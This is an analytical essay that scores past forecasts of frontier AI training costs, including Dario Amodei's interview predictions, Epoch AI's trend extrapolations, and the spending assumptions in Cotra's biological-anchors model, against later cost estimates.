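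Dario Amodei's most quoted forecast dates from 26 June 2024, in *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), a podcast from Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He saw a good chance that models would become better than most people at most things "if we go to 10 or a hundred billion" dollars, provided that algorithms and chips also kept improving. He said of spending at that level, "I think that will happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027". When the host, Nicolai Tangen, asked whether he expected a $10 billion model the following year, Amodei replied that training on that order "could start sometime in 2025".

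Journalists reported this exchange differently. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* said costs could reach $10 billion or even $100 billion in as little as three years. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* said they could reach $100 billion "over the next decade", a much weaker claim than Amodei's. It also said $10 billion models could start appearing within a year, whereas Amodei had talked about starting to train them. The difference matters for scoring because GPT-4, for example, was released seven months after its training ended.

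In November 2024 he gave the Lex Fridman Podcast the series of figures that two outlets read differently, starting at about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. His wording was less certain for later years. He said companies were "going to" reach a few billion in 2025, "may" go above $10 billion in 2026, and would have "ambitions" to build $100 billion clusters by 2027, although he expected all of it to happen. He also said $100 billion might not buy enough computing, in which case developers would need still more scale or more efficient methods.

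He was less specific in 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that researchers had forecast the scaling trends would continue even when models cost $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion to train, "which now we're getting to". He gave no date, and "now" could apply to all three figures or only to the last, so little of the statement can be checked against later events.

Between September 2023 and November 2024, the predicted date for a possible $10 billion model slipped from 2025 to 2026.

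### What he was pricing

Amodei never defined his terms, but his starting figure narrows down what he meant. He said in 2023 that the most expensive models cost about $100 million within a factor of two, which gives a range of $50 million to $200 million. GPT-4 was the obvious example. The estimates for its final run at rental prices ($78 million) and for its full development (roughly $140 million to $190 million) both fall in that range. Its amortised cost of $40 million falls just below it, and its cluster was worth $800 million, eight times his figure.

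So his 2023 forecast was not about clusters, and the April 2024 one almost certainly wasn't either, since it started from the same $100 million. A $1 billion cluster in 2024 would have been barely larger than the one OpenAI had used two years earlier, which does not fit the tenfold increase he described. The June remark also starts from $100 million for a model. Only the November series could plausibly be entirely about clusters.

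The table still scores each claim both ways, because people have quoted his numbers in both senses. The run scores use rental prices, which is the more generous method and a natural one for the head of a company that rents its computing.

| Date of statement | Claim | As the cost of a run | As the price of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About $1 billion in 2024, from several developers | Missed at face value | Met |
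| September 2023 | Several billion in 2025, perhaps $10 billion | Missed | Met for several billion |
| April 2024 | Closer to $1 billion for models released in late 2024 or early 2025 | Undeterminable | Met |
| April 2024 | Towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Almost certainly missed | Met |
| June 2024 | Training of $10 billion models could start in 2025 | Almost certainly missed | Probably met |
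| June 2024 | $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027 | Not yet due | Met for $10 billion |
| November 2024 | About $1 billion now, within a factor of three | Undeterminable | Met |
| November 2024 | A few billion in 2025 | Missed | Met |
| November 2024 | Above $10 billion in 2026 | Almost certainly missed | Met |
| November 2024 | Ambitions for $100 billion clusters by 2027 | Not about a run | Ambition met, construction not yet due |

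### Why the run forecasts missed

The best evidence for 2024 is Denain and Wu's estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on all its final training runs combined, which would rule out a billion-dollar run there. Another company could have spent more on one model, but Amodei had predicted that several companies would have billion-dollar models.

His forecast for 2025 was no more accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year. Denain and Wu found that other companies put between 10% and 23% of their R&D compute spending into final training runs. If Anthropic did the same, its final runs cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion in total. The same calculation gave about $0.8 billion for OpenAI.

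A $10 billion run is also physically out of reach, including for companies such as Google that publish less about their costs. It would need nearly 5 gigawatts of power for 90 days, or about half that if the cost is calculated at rental prices. Epoch AI expected only five American sites to pass even 1 gigawatt during 2026. A developer could combine several sites, but it would have to divert most of them from customers and experiments for three months.

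Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. Its first-half expense, as reported by EconoTimes, and its third-quarter expense total $18.8 billion. A $5 billion run, the lower of the two figures Amodei gave Klein, would have accounted for more than a quarter of that total, and a $10 billion run for more than half.

His forecast was more accurate if he meant the full cost of developing a model. The record run of July 2026 cost about $800 million at rental prices, which implies about $1.8 billion with experiments included, and staff would add to that. On this reading, models costing a few billion dollars arrived in 2026, about a year later than he told Fridman they would, and there is still no sign of a $10 billion model.

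The largest training systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, a site with a third of a gigawatt costs $10 billion. If the cost of the biggest sites rose steadily from 2024 to 2026, it passed $10 billion around the end of 2025, which is why June's claim about clusters that year is scored "probably".

But these correct predictions took little foresight. When Amodei spoke to Fridman in November 2024, Amazon was already building a $10 billion campus in Mississippi, as DCD noted in its article on the interview. OpenAI had by then shown the White House a document about a five-gigawatt data centre, part of what DCD called its desire for a $100 billion site. So the "ambitions" that he expected by 2027 already existed. Predicting whether anyone will complete a $100 billion cluster by the end of 2027 does take foresight,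 and the outcome is still unknown.

### How much the error factor changes

In the November 2024 interview, Amodei applied his factor-of-three margin of error only to the present-day figure. If it also applied to his other figures, a forecast of $1 billion would cover anything from about $330 million to $3 billion.

This changes the verdict for 2024 from missed to undeterminable. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, would qualify if it accounted for about 70% of the company's spending on final runs, which is quite possible for a model of its size. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s, the biggest kind of system at the time, would have cost $430 million, which is also within the range. The forecast can't be judged as met, because Amodei was describing several developers in 2023 and most of them in 2024, and there is no comparable evidence for the others.

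His wording to Klein leads to the same conclusion without any error factor. A model "closer in cost" to $1 billion than to $100 million must cost at least $550 million if one measures the distance in dollars, but only $320 million if one measures it in multiples, as people usually do with quantities that grow tenfold. GPT-4.5 cost less than the first threshold but may have reached the second.

The factor of three helps the 2025 forecast less. If "a few billion" means $3 billion, the bottom of the range is $1 billion, slightly more than the estimates for all of OpenAI's or Anthropic's final runs that year. The forecast still narrowly misses, but the estimates are uncertain enough that one unusually large run could make it correct. For the 2026 forecast of $5 billion, the factor lowers the threshold to about $1.7 billion. Given the usual error range for the July 2026 record, there is about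 a 20% chance that this run cost that much, and a 1% to 2% chance that it cost $5 billion.

If costs grew tenfold a year, as forecast, a factor-of-three margin of error would cover a delay of only about six months. But actual costs have grown far more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year as measured by Cottier and colleagues. At that rate costs take about fifteen months to triple, so a forecast can be more than a year late and still count as correct. The outside estimates used to check such forecasts have error ranges at least as wide. Most claims about a single year will therefore be impossible to judge unless they are wrong by a factor of ten.

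### The range of the June 2024 remark

The forecast of "10 or a hundred billion" in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027" is too broad to be of much use to a developer planning a budget, because it spans a factor of ten in cost and three years in timing. Starting from $100 million in mid-2024, costs would have to grow a hundredfold each year to reach $100 billion by the end of 2025, but less than fourfold each year to reach $10 billion by the end of 2027. Either outcome would fulfill the forecast.

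Readers noticed at the time how broad the forecast was. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article compared it to predicting that the site would publish another AI story within six hours to a year, between 400 and 40,000 words long. The article judged that the $100 billion estimate "seems to be on track", citing growing chip sales and reported plans for a $100 billion data centre, though neither is the cost of training a model.

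Amodei's forecast will fail only if no training run has cost $10 billion by the end of 2027. His mention of $100 billion does not change that. Failure now looks like the most likely outcome. If the record training cost, measured at rental prices, grows 2.4-fold a year from its July 2026 level of $800 million, it will reach about $3 billion by the end of 2027 and $10 billion in mid-2029. To reach $10 billion by the end of 2027, it would have to grow more than fivefold a year.

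His follow-up answer to Tangen was much easier to prove wrong because it named one amount and one year, though he said only that training "could" start in 2025. Strictly, a run that began in December 2025 would count, even though most of its cost would appear in the 2026 accounts. Anthropic spent roughly $12 billion on all its computing from October 2025 to June 2026, so such a run would have left very little for anything else.

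Another reader commenting on the same article made a more testable forecast, betting that no $10 billion model would appear until after 2030. This person reasoned that developers would stay with billion-dollar models while they improved their methods, and that chief executives would want to be quite sure of a return before spending ten times as much. The cost of the most expensive run has about doubled each year since GPT-4. If that continues, the $10 billion run will come in early 2030, so the anonymous commenter may turn out to be a year or so too pessimistic. On the same trend, Amodei's dates of 2025 and 2026 were at least three years too early.

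### Other executives talked about hardware

Sam Altman's best-known figure, more than $100 million for GPT-4, was for a model OpenAI had already trained. The larger sums that the press reported alongside Amodei's forecasts in 2024 were for chips and buildings.

Elon Musk wanted to buy 300,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware, which put the price of each at $30,000 to $40,000. The chips alone would cost $9 billion to $12 billion. This was a plan to buy hardware and did not include a price for a training run. Using $12 billion of equipment for ninety days would cost its owner only about $0.7 billion.

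Musk's prediction has probably come true in dollars if it is read as a claim about the cost of a cluster, whichever chips he bought. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year. At the 2024 ratio between rents and purchase prices, hardware that earns that much would be worth more than $30 billion. Whether the prediction has come true for a single training run can't be determined, because SpaceX's filings don't give the training cost of any Grok model.

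OpenAI's plan for five gigawatts was larger. DCD, which first published the document, describes a single site with about two million GPUs. At Epoch AI's more recent prices, five gigawatts would cost $150 billion to $190 billion, well above the $100 billion that people associated with the plan. The site would be one of the few proposed where a developer could spend about $10 billion on a single 90-day run. But OpenAI gave no firm date, and a source at the company told DCD that the five gigawatts were "illustrative" of the scale it thought necessary, not definitive.

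When an executive announces a chip purchase or a site's capacity in gigawatts, outsiders can verify it, because suppliers record the orders and satellites photograph the buildings. But the announcement doesn't commit the company to using the hardware for any particular model.

### What executives know, and what they want

Amodei had better information about his own company than any outside analyst, including what its models had cost and how much computing it had on order. According to Fortune (2026), building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so an executive who describes next year's clusters is partly reporting what companies have already contracted for. This probably explains why the forecasts do so well one or two years ahead when they are read as being about clusters.

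A training run is different because a developer can decide much later how to divide its computers among training, experiments and customers. Amodei could not know in 2023 how Anthropic would make that choice in 2025, let alone how OpenAI or Google would. He often signalled his uncertainty. He qualified his 2023 figure for existing models with "by all accounts", and in November 2024 he introduced the billion-dollar scale with "I would guess".

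In the summer of 2023 he had told Dwarkesh Patel that scaling laws were very predictable, but that his record on commercial questions, such as when AI products would take off, was "terrible". He didn't see anyone whose record was great, either. How much a company will spend on one model depends both on what the scaling laws indicate a larger run would achieve and on whether the company thinks customers and investors will pay for it.

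Amodei made several of his forecasts in conversations with investors. Midha recalls that when Amodei was starting Anthropic and asked for "500", he assumed Amodei meant $500,000, and Amodei corrected him to $500 million. When Tangen, who runs what his podcast calls the largest single investor in the world, remarked that Anthropic didn't have enough money for a $10 billion model, Amodei said it had raised a little over $8 billion and was always interested in getting to the next level of scale. Shibu (2024), in *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?*, compared the $450 million that Anthropic raised in its Series C in May 2023 with an average of about $59 million for American start-ups at that stage, and concluded that most would be unable to join the race. High forecasts make an established company's fundraising look necessary, and they may discourage new competitors.

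Training costs remained part of the case for raising capital in 2026. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June. Three days later its president, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference that training and serving models had "a really big upfront cost", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). She said frontier companies would need access to capital and thought the public market was well suited to providing it, but she gave no figure for a training run. By November, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, several times the cost of the $10 billion model.

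Such forecasts are also useful in politics. In its document for the White House, OpenAI pitched the economic benefits of huge data centres to particular states. Amodei told Fridman there was a lot of determination to build the computing "within this country", and he repeated his $10 billion figure to a foreign-policy audience in 2025. If the most capable models cost billions, governments need to deal with only a handful of companies, and those companies have a strong claim on governments' attention.

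None of this proves that Amodei inflated his numbers. Exaggerating costs could have scared investors off. His forecasts of the technology came from the same belief in scaling, so he may simply have expected spending to rise with it. He would have given much the same figures in 2024 whether he believed them or chose them to attract investors, so we can't tell which from his statements alone.

Amodei's spending decisions are more informative than his interviews. He had once suggested a figure of $10 billion for a single model in 2025, but Anthropic spent less than half of that on R&D compute for all its models that year. In February 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discussed whether Anthropic was buying too little computing given his timelines. Fortune reports that in the same month he explained why he couldn't commit to $1 trillion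 a year of computing for 2027, even though part of him wondered whether revenue would keep growing tenfold. When a mistake could have bankrupted the company, he planned for slower growth than his boldest forecasts implied.

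## Forecasts drawn from past cost growth

Forecasters outside the companies can't see next year's budgets, but they can measure how fast training costs have risen and assume that the rise will continue. An analyst first estimates what each leading model cost to train. The next step is to chart those costs against release dates, on a scale where each step up means ten times as much money, and to fit a straight line through the points. A straight line on such a chart means that costs multiply by the same factor every year. The forecast is then simple compound growth:

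future cost = starting cost × (growth factor)^(years ahead)

Both of the formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Epoch AI alone has published growth factors ranging from 1.6 to 3.5 a year. Over seven years, the lowest multiplies a cost by 27 and the highest by more than 6,000.

### Forty-one models and one line

Cottier and colleagues produced the best-known forecast of this kind in May 2024 and have since revised it. They started with 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database and kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and December 2023 and had training compute estimates. They then kept the 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released.

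The researchers estimated the amortised cost of each model's final training run, so the trend leaves out experiments and staff. Most of the hardware prices came from 142 purchase and rental prices that they compiled. Google doesn't sell its TPU chips, so they estimated that each one cost the company about $5,000, a figure between a rough manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU.

The fitted line rises 2.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices give almost the same rate, 2.5. (Readers may also come across an interval of 2.0 to 3.1, which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, gave on a web page that used 45 models and a 95% interval. The figures here are from the latest version of the paper.)

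The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated cost of any single model. It hardly changes if the sample is the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10, or if hardware is assumed to lose value somewhat faster or slower. But it rises to 3.0 times a year if the TPU models are left out. The trend line also accounts for only 58% of the variation in costs (measured on the logarithmic scale). The interval of 2.0 to 2.9 covers uncertainty about past growth, but not the possibility that future growth will be different.

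### What compounding does to $40 million

Cottier and colleagues applied the growth rate to GPT-4, the most expensive model in their data, at $40 million in March 2023. They concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The table shows projections from the same starting point at the central rate, at both ends of the interval, and at a faster rate that Epoch AI published later.

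| Growth per year | July 2025 | December 2026 | Reaches $1 billion | March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | $200 million | $530 million | Late 2027 | $5 billion |
| 2.4 times | $300 million | $1.0 billion | Late 2026 | $18 billion |
| 2.9 times | $470 million | $2.1 billion | Early 2026 | $69 billion |
| 3.5 times | $730 million | $4.2 billion | Late 2025 | $257 billion |

The first three rows differ by less than two years on the date of the first billion-dollar run, but their projected costs for 2030 differ by a factor of more than thirteen. The dates are further apart for larger sums. Depending on which of the three growth rates is used, a $10 billion run arrives between spring 2028 and early 2031, and a $100 billion run between mid-2030 and mid-2034.

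The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, which shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. It also shows the computing used to train frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first of these two rates by the second gives 3.4, so the dashboard's cost growth may be faster than Cottier and colleagues' simply because it focuses on recent language models. Their sample goes back to 2015 and includes game-playing and image systems.

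A third rate in circulation comes from the headline of Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, which summarises the same research. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* prints this headline directly above a sentence giving the growth as 2.4 times a year, but at that rate costs double every nine and a half months. Doubling every eight months means growing 2.8 times a year, which is closer to the research paper's rate without TPU models. Extending the eight-month doubling from GPT-4 gives $58 billion for March 2030, over three times the figure from growth of 2.4 times a year.

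### A median of $140 billion

In April 2024, a month before the paper came out, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla gave Fortune a much higher figure, a median forecast of $140 billion by 2030 for the hardware cost of training the most expensive model (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). He assumed that each year the computing needed would grow fourfold and efficiency would improve 1.3-fold, so costs would roughly triple.

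The $140 billion figure fits the cost of a training run much better than the price of a cluster. If GPT-4's $40 million training cost triples every year, it reaches $140 billion in August 2030. At the same rate, the $800 million cost of GPT-4's cluster would reach that amount in late 2027. Most of the difference between $140 billion and the $18 billion in the table therefore comes from assuming that costs triple each year instead of growing by a factor of 2.4.

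Sevilla called the median "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" and contrasted it with a forecast that takes everything into account. Epoch AI's chart also showed a very wide range around it. The same article quotes Lennart Heim, who worked on the governance of computing power and had warned that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s. Five more years of tripling after 2030 would push the cost past that level. Heim argued that the trend has to stop somewhere, since a model would have to be very capable to justify spending even 1% of GDP on one run.

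A year earlier, Epoch AI had tried to allow for such a slowdown in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), also by Cottier, which covered 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022. Developers often hadn't disclosed how many chips they used or for how long, so Cottier mostly estimated costs by dividing each system's training FLOP by the FLOP a dollar would buy from a typical GPU of the time, assuming 35% utilisation and two years of use. Costs had grown about 3.1 times a year across all the systems, but only 1.6 times a year among the 25 largest-scale ones.

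Cottier then asked when a run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extending the faster rate from Minerva, a Google model that cost an estimated $3.27 million, gave 2032, and the slower rate gave 2047. Cottier trusted neither and made a best guess, based partly on intuition, of $380 million at the start of 2025, with a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion and the cost then growing by a factor of 1.6 each year. On that path, the cost reaches $1 billion in early 2027, about $4 billion in 2030, and $233 billion around 2040.

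### Forecasts for 2030 that count capital

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether physical limits would stop training compute from growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered electric power, chip production, training data, and the delays that grow with model size because some calculations can't start until others finish. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would be the first limit reached.

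The study did not examine whether anyone would pay for such a run. The hundreds of billions of dollars it mentions are the capital that developers would have to invest in expansion over several years. It gives no cost for the run itself, but its assumptions about power allow a rough estimate. The run would draw about 6 gigawatts in total and last 216 days, three times the 72 days that Meta spent training Llama 3.1 405B. At Epoch AI's 2026 prices for a typical site, 6 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $175 billion to build, and using it for 216 days would cost about $23 billion.

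Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, estimates that a training cluster would cost about $200 billion, while the amortised cost of developing one model would be "billions". Its summary says the largest models of 2030 "will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars", which a reader could mistake for the cost of developing a single model.

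The cluster figure follows from the trend in hardware spending, which grows 1.9 times a year by the report's estimate. The largest training systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion, and six years of growth at that rate gives $190 billion to $235 billion. The forecast of "billions" for a model is less consistent with the report's other estimates. Those have training costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and growing 2.5 times a year, which gives tens of billions by 2030. A 90-day run on a $200 billion cluster would cost about $11 billion, so "billions" is probably too low unless the run is short or uses only part of the cluster.

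| Forecast | Figure for 2030 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023, best guess | About $4 billion | Final run |
| Sevilla, April 2024 | $140 billion | Final run, most likely |
| Cottier and colleagues' rate, from GPT-4 | $18 billion | Final run, amortised |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Hundreds of billions | Capital |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | About $200 billion | Capital |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | "Billions" | Development of one model, amortised |

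### The trend against Grok 4

The most expensive model for which Epoch AI has published a cost is xAI's Grok 4, at $500 million. This is almost certainly the record on Poleg's chart, which uses the same database. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the record was already a year old in July 2026.

Extrapolating from GPT-4's cost at 2.4 times a year gives $300 million by the time Grok 4 came out. Grok 4 cost well above that, and slightly more than the top of the interval. The central forecast for December 2026 is $1.0 billion, and even the bottom of the interval for that date is above Grok 4's cost. A single model's estimated cost can therefore make the trend look too slow or too fast, depending on the date of the comparison.

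The other two forecasts of run costs were even more accurate for July 2025, with tripling giving $510 million and the 2023 best guess giving $480 million. Neither result is strong evidence, because the 2023 range was so wide that most plausible outcomes would have fallen inside it. The three forecasts were within a factor of two of one another for 2025 but range from $4 billion to $140 billion for 2030, so a good match so far is no reason to prefer one of them.

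Cottier and colleagues expected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. With a few weeks left, no published estimate reaches that figure, and the forecast will fail on the public record unless someone publishes a cost estimate for a larger model. If it fails, it will have been too high by only a factor of two, which is less than ten months of growth at the forecast rate. On the same record, Amodei's suggestion of a $10 billion model by 2025 was too high by a factor of twenty. Cottier and colleagues had noted that his expectation of runs costing close to a billion dollars in 2024 was ahead of the historical trend.

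Grok 4's cost is itself uncertain. Epoch AI calculated it once by multiplying an estimated 246 million H100-hours by a rent of about $2 an hour, and again by adding up depreciation and electricity. Both methods gave $490 million. For older models, the rental figure was about twice the amortised one, but Grok 4's amortised cost shouldn't be doubled to estimate its rental cost, because the rental calculation already gives $490 million. The highest known training cost at rental prices is therefore nearer $500 million than $800 million, which weakens the case that any run had reached $1 billion on that basis by late 2026.

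However, Grok 4 took an estimated 5e26 FLOP, which would cost $1 billion at 35% utilisation and $2.50 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's figure is lower because it uses a lower rental price and more computation per chip-hour. Its numbers imply 57% utilisation, above the 30% to 50% it considers typical, although xAI may have used a less precise number format that runs faster. Epoch AI based both the chip-hours and the FLOP largely on statements from xAI, which it describes as often vague.

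### What can bend the line

Few models set cost records, so the trend since 2023 depends on very little data. Only two models in Epoch AI's table, Llama 3.1 405B (at $50 million) and Grok 4, cost more than GPT-4. Without Grok 4, the cost of the most expensive known run would have risen by a quarter since March 2023, and analysts would probably think growth had stopped.

The choice of starting model can matter as much as the growth rate. Every row below uses 2.4 times a year.

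| Starting model | Estimated cost | Release | Reaches $1 billion | March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $2 million | May 2020 | Mid-2027 | $11 billion |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | March 2023 | Late 2026 | $18 billion |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $30 million | December 2023 | Late 2027 | $7 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $50 million | July 2024 | Late 2027 | $7 billion |
| Grok 4 | $500 million | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | $30 billion |

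The growth rate measured between two famous models depends on which model is the starting point. Training costs grew 2.9-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but only 2.4-fold a year from OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI Five came out five months before GPT-3 and cost twice as much. An error in the starting cost also changes the projected dates. If GPT-4 cost $160 million, the top of its error range, the trend would have reached $1 billion in April 2025. If it cost $12 million, the date would be spring 2028.

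Undisclosed models can mislead a forecaster even more. When Cottier's first study came out in January 2023, the most expensive system in it was Minerva, at $3.27 million. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, at about twelve times that cost, but had not announced it. The study's naive extrapolation from Minerva gave only $60 million for the start of 2025. Cottier's best guess did better because it used a higher starting figure to allow for bias in the estimates.

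Similarly, the published record may have stalled since July 2025 only because companies now disclose less. Epoch AI's table has no cost estimate for GPT-4.5 or for any model released after Grok 4, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. But Epoch AI also found that total spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those totals include the computing used to serve customers and run experiments, but they make it unlikely that the largest runs stopped growing in July 2025, when Grok 4 was released.

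One reason for slower growth is that developers can't keep making training runs longer. According to Epoch AI, the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If a run goes on too long, a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms overtakes it. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

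If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the 2.4-fold annual growth, costs would grow only 1.7-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of models. If growth slowed to that rate in May 2027, the forecast for March 2030 would fall from $18 billion to about $7 billion. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but then they would need to build or rent larger clusters sooner.

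Cheaper computing could either slow or speed up the growth of training costs. A developer that wants a run of a fixed size pays less when chips improve. In 2024 Sevilla assumed that chip performance per dollar would grow 1.3 times a year, whereas the figure on Epoch AI's dashboard is now 1.49. Over six years, the faster rate would make a 2e29 FLOP run cost less than half what it would at the slower rate. A developer with a fixed budget would spend just as much and train a larger model. So far, developers have increased their spending even as computing has become cheaper.

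The improvement also comes in bursts. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two runs of the same size could therefore cost very different amounts if one took place just before the new chips arrived and the other a year later.

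## Spending assumptions in models of when advanced AI arrives

Some forecasters estimate future training costs only as a step towards a different forecast, the year when AI becomes capable enough to transform the economy. They estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system. Then they look for the first year in which a developer could afford that much computing and would be willing to pay for it:

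affordable compute = willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar

Willingness to spend is the most that any developer would pay for one training run in a given year. Better algorithms also bring forward the arrival of advanced AI, because they reduce the computing it needs.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" made this method well known. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, enough to make economic growth ten times faster. She based her estimates of the computation required on biology. One starts from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, another from the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. Nobody can check these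 estimates until such a system exists, but part of her spending forecast can be checked now because it covers years that have already passed.

### How far a spending error moves the date

Suppose spending doubles every two years and FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half, roughly as Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. Together that makes 0.9 doublings a year, so affordable compute grows 1.87-fold annually. If the forecaster set spending ten times too high, the date slips by however long compute takes to grow tenfold:

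delay in years = log(size of the error) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

That comes to 3.7 years. If compute grows fourfold a year, the same mistake costs only 1.7 years.

| What grows | Yearly growth | Delay from a twofold error | Delay from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable compute, as above | 1.87 times | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Training compute, once runs stop getting longer | 2.5 to 3 times | 0.6 to 0.8 years | 2.1 to 2.5 years |
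| Training compute, fast growth | 4 times | 0.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Training compute and algorithms combined | 10.7 times | 0.3 years | 1.0 year |

The range of 2.5 to 3 comes from a 2025 podcast in which two Epoch AI researchers discussed how fast computing would grow without longer training runs. The figure of 10.7 comes from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective. It combines 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year.

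A large error in the level of spending may therefore have little effect on these models' forecasts, but an error in its growth rate matters more because it compounds. If spending doubled every 8.4 years instead of every two, affordable compute would take 19 years to grow a thousandfold, not 11. The 8.4-year figure is a forecast from a 2022 tournament.

### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Cotra expected a developer to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, for reasons Hadshar quotes at length in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Reaching that figure would require spending on the largest run to double about every six months, which Cotra thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google. She thought several companies would pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced promising research but very little revenue.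 She also suspected that the biggest runs had not been published.

For later years, Cotra worked backwards from 2040. The largest technology companies each held at least $50 billion in cash and had a market value around ten times their cash. She guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project that might produce transformative AI, which would raise $100 billion to $500 billion. A whole project might cost two to ten times the computing for its final run, so she settled on $100 billion for that run.

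If spending grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, it doubles every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, while Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5. Cotra assumed that spending would eventually reach about 1% of the largest economy's GDP and from then on grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme. If spending doubled exactly every two years, it would reach that 1% share around 2042, at more than $400 billion for one run.

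Cotra's main forecast for 2025 was too high by about a factor of two. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million at rental prices, the same basis she used, which is between her main forecast and her conservative one of $300 million. She wrote in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation makes the error slightly larger. Her projected spending reaches about $2 billion by the end of 2026, four times the highest published estimate.

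Cotra's spending path may prove too low in later years. It rises 1.4-fold a year after 2025, whereas Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 2.4-fold a year. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4 onwards, they would overtake Cotra's path in early 2027 and reach 1% of American GDP around 2033, nearly a decade before her path does.

Cotra made a larger error about the price of computing. In August 2022 she updated her model, noting that newer chips were two to three times better value, that big companies got discounts and that utilisation had improved. She now estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8e18 FLOP in 2025, so a billion dollars would buy 3.8e27 FLOP. Grok 4's developers got about 1e18 FLOP per dollar. Their run was seven to eight times smaller than the one she expected, a delay of a little over three years if compute grows 1.87-fold a year. About two thirds of that delay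 comes from the price of computing and one third from spending.

In the same update, Cotra said a billion-dollar run by 2025 looked "a little less likely" because of the slump in tech stocks, but she brought her median date for transformative AI forward from 2050 to 2040.

### The superforecasters' $35 million

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with strong forecasting records how much the largest AI experiment would cost. About thirty of these "superforecasters" answered. Their median forecast was $35 million by the end of 2024, with spending doubling only every 8.4 years after that.

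GPT-4's training run, which cost about $40 million and was still unannounced, had probably exceeded the forecast before the tournament closed. The long-range forecast was even less accurate. Doubling every 8.4 years from $35 million gives about $300 million in 2050, but training Grok 4 cost more than that in 2025.

According to Hadshar, many of the forecasters multiplied costs at the time by a modest factor. Some argued that the most expensive runs had stayed at around $10 million for years, and others that companies were cutting costs or that developers would run short of text. Cotra based a forecast on what the richest companies could pay if they had a strong reason to, and came much closer to actual spending.

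With the superforecasters' figures for spending, hardware and algorithms, Cotra's model gives a median arrival date for advanced AI of about 2090 instead of 2050. Hadshar found that the growth rate of spending explained more of this gap than any other input.

### Spending that rises as AI improves

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends Cotra's method to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. Like Cotra, he counts the money spent on the largest single run, but he doesn't fix the path of spending in advance. In his model, as AI automates more work, the economy grows and developers have more to spend on the next run.

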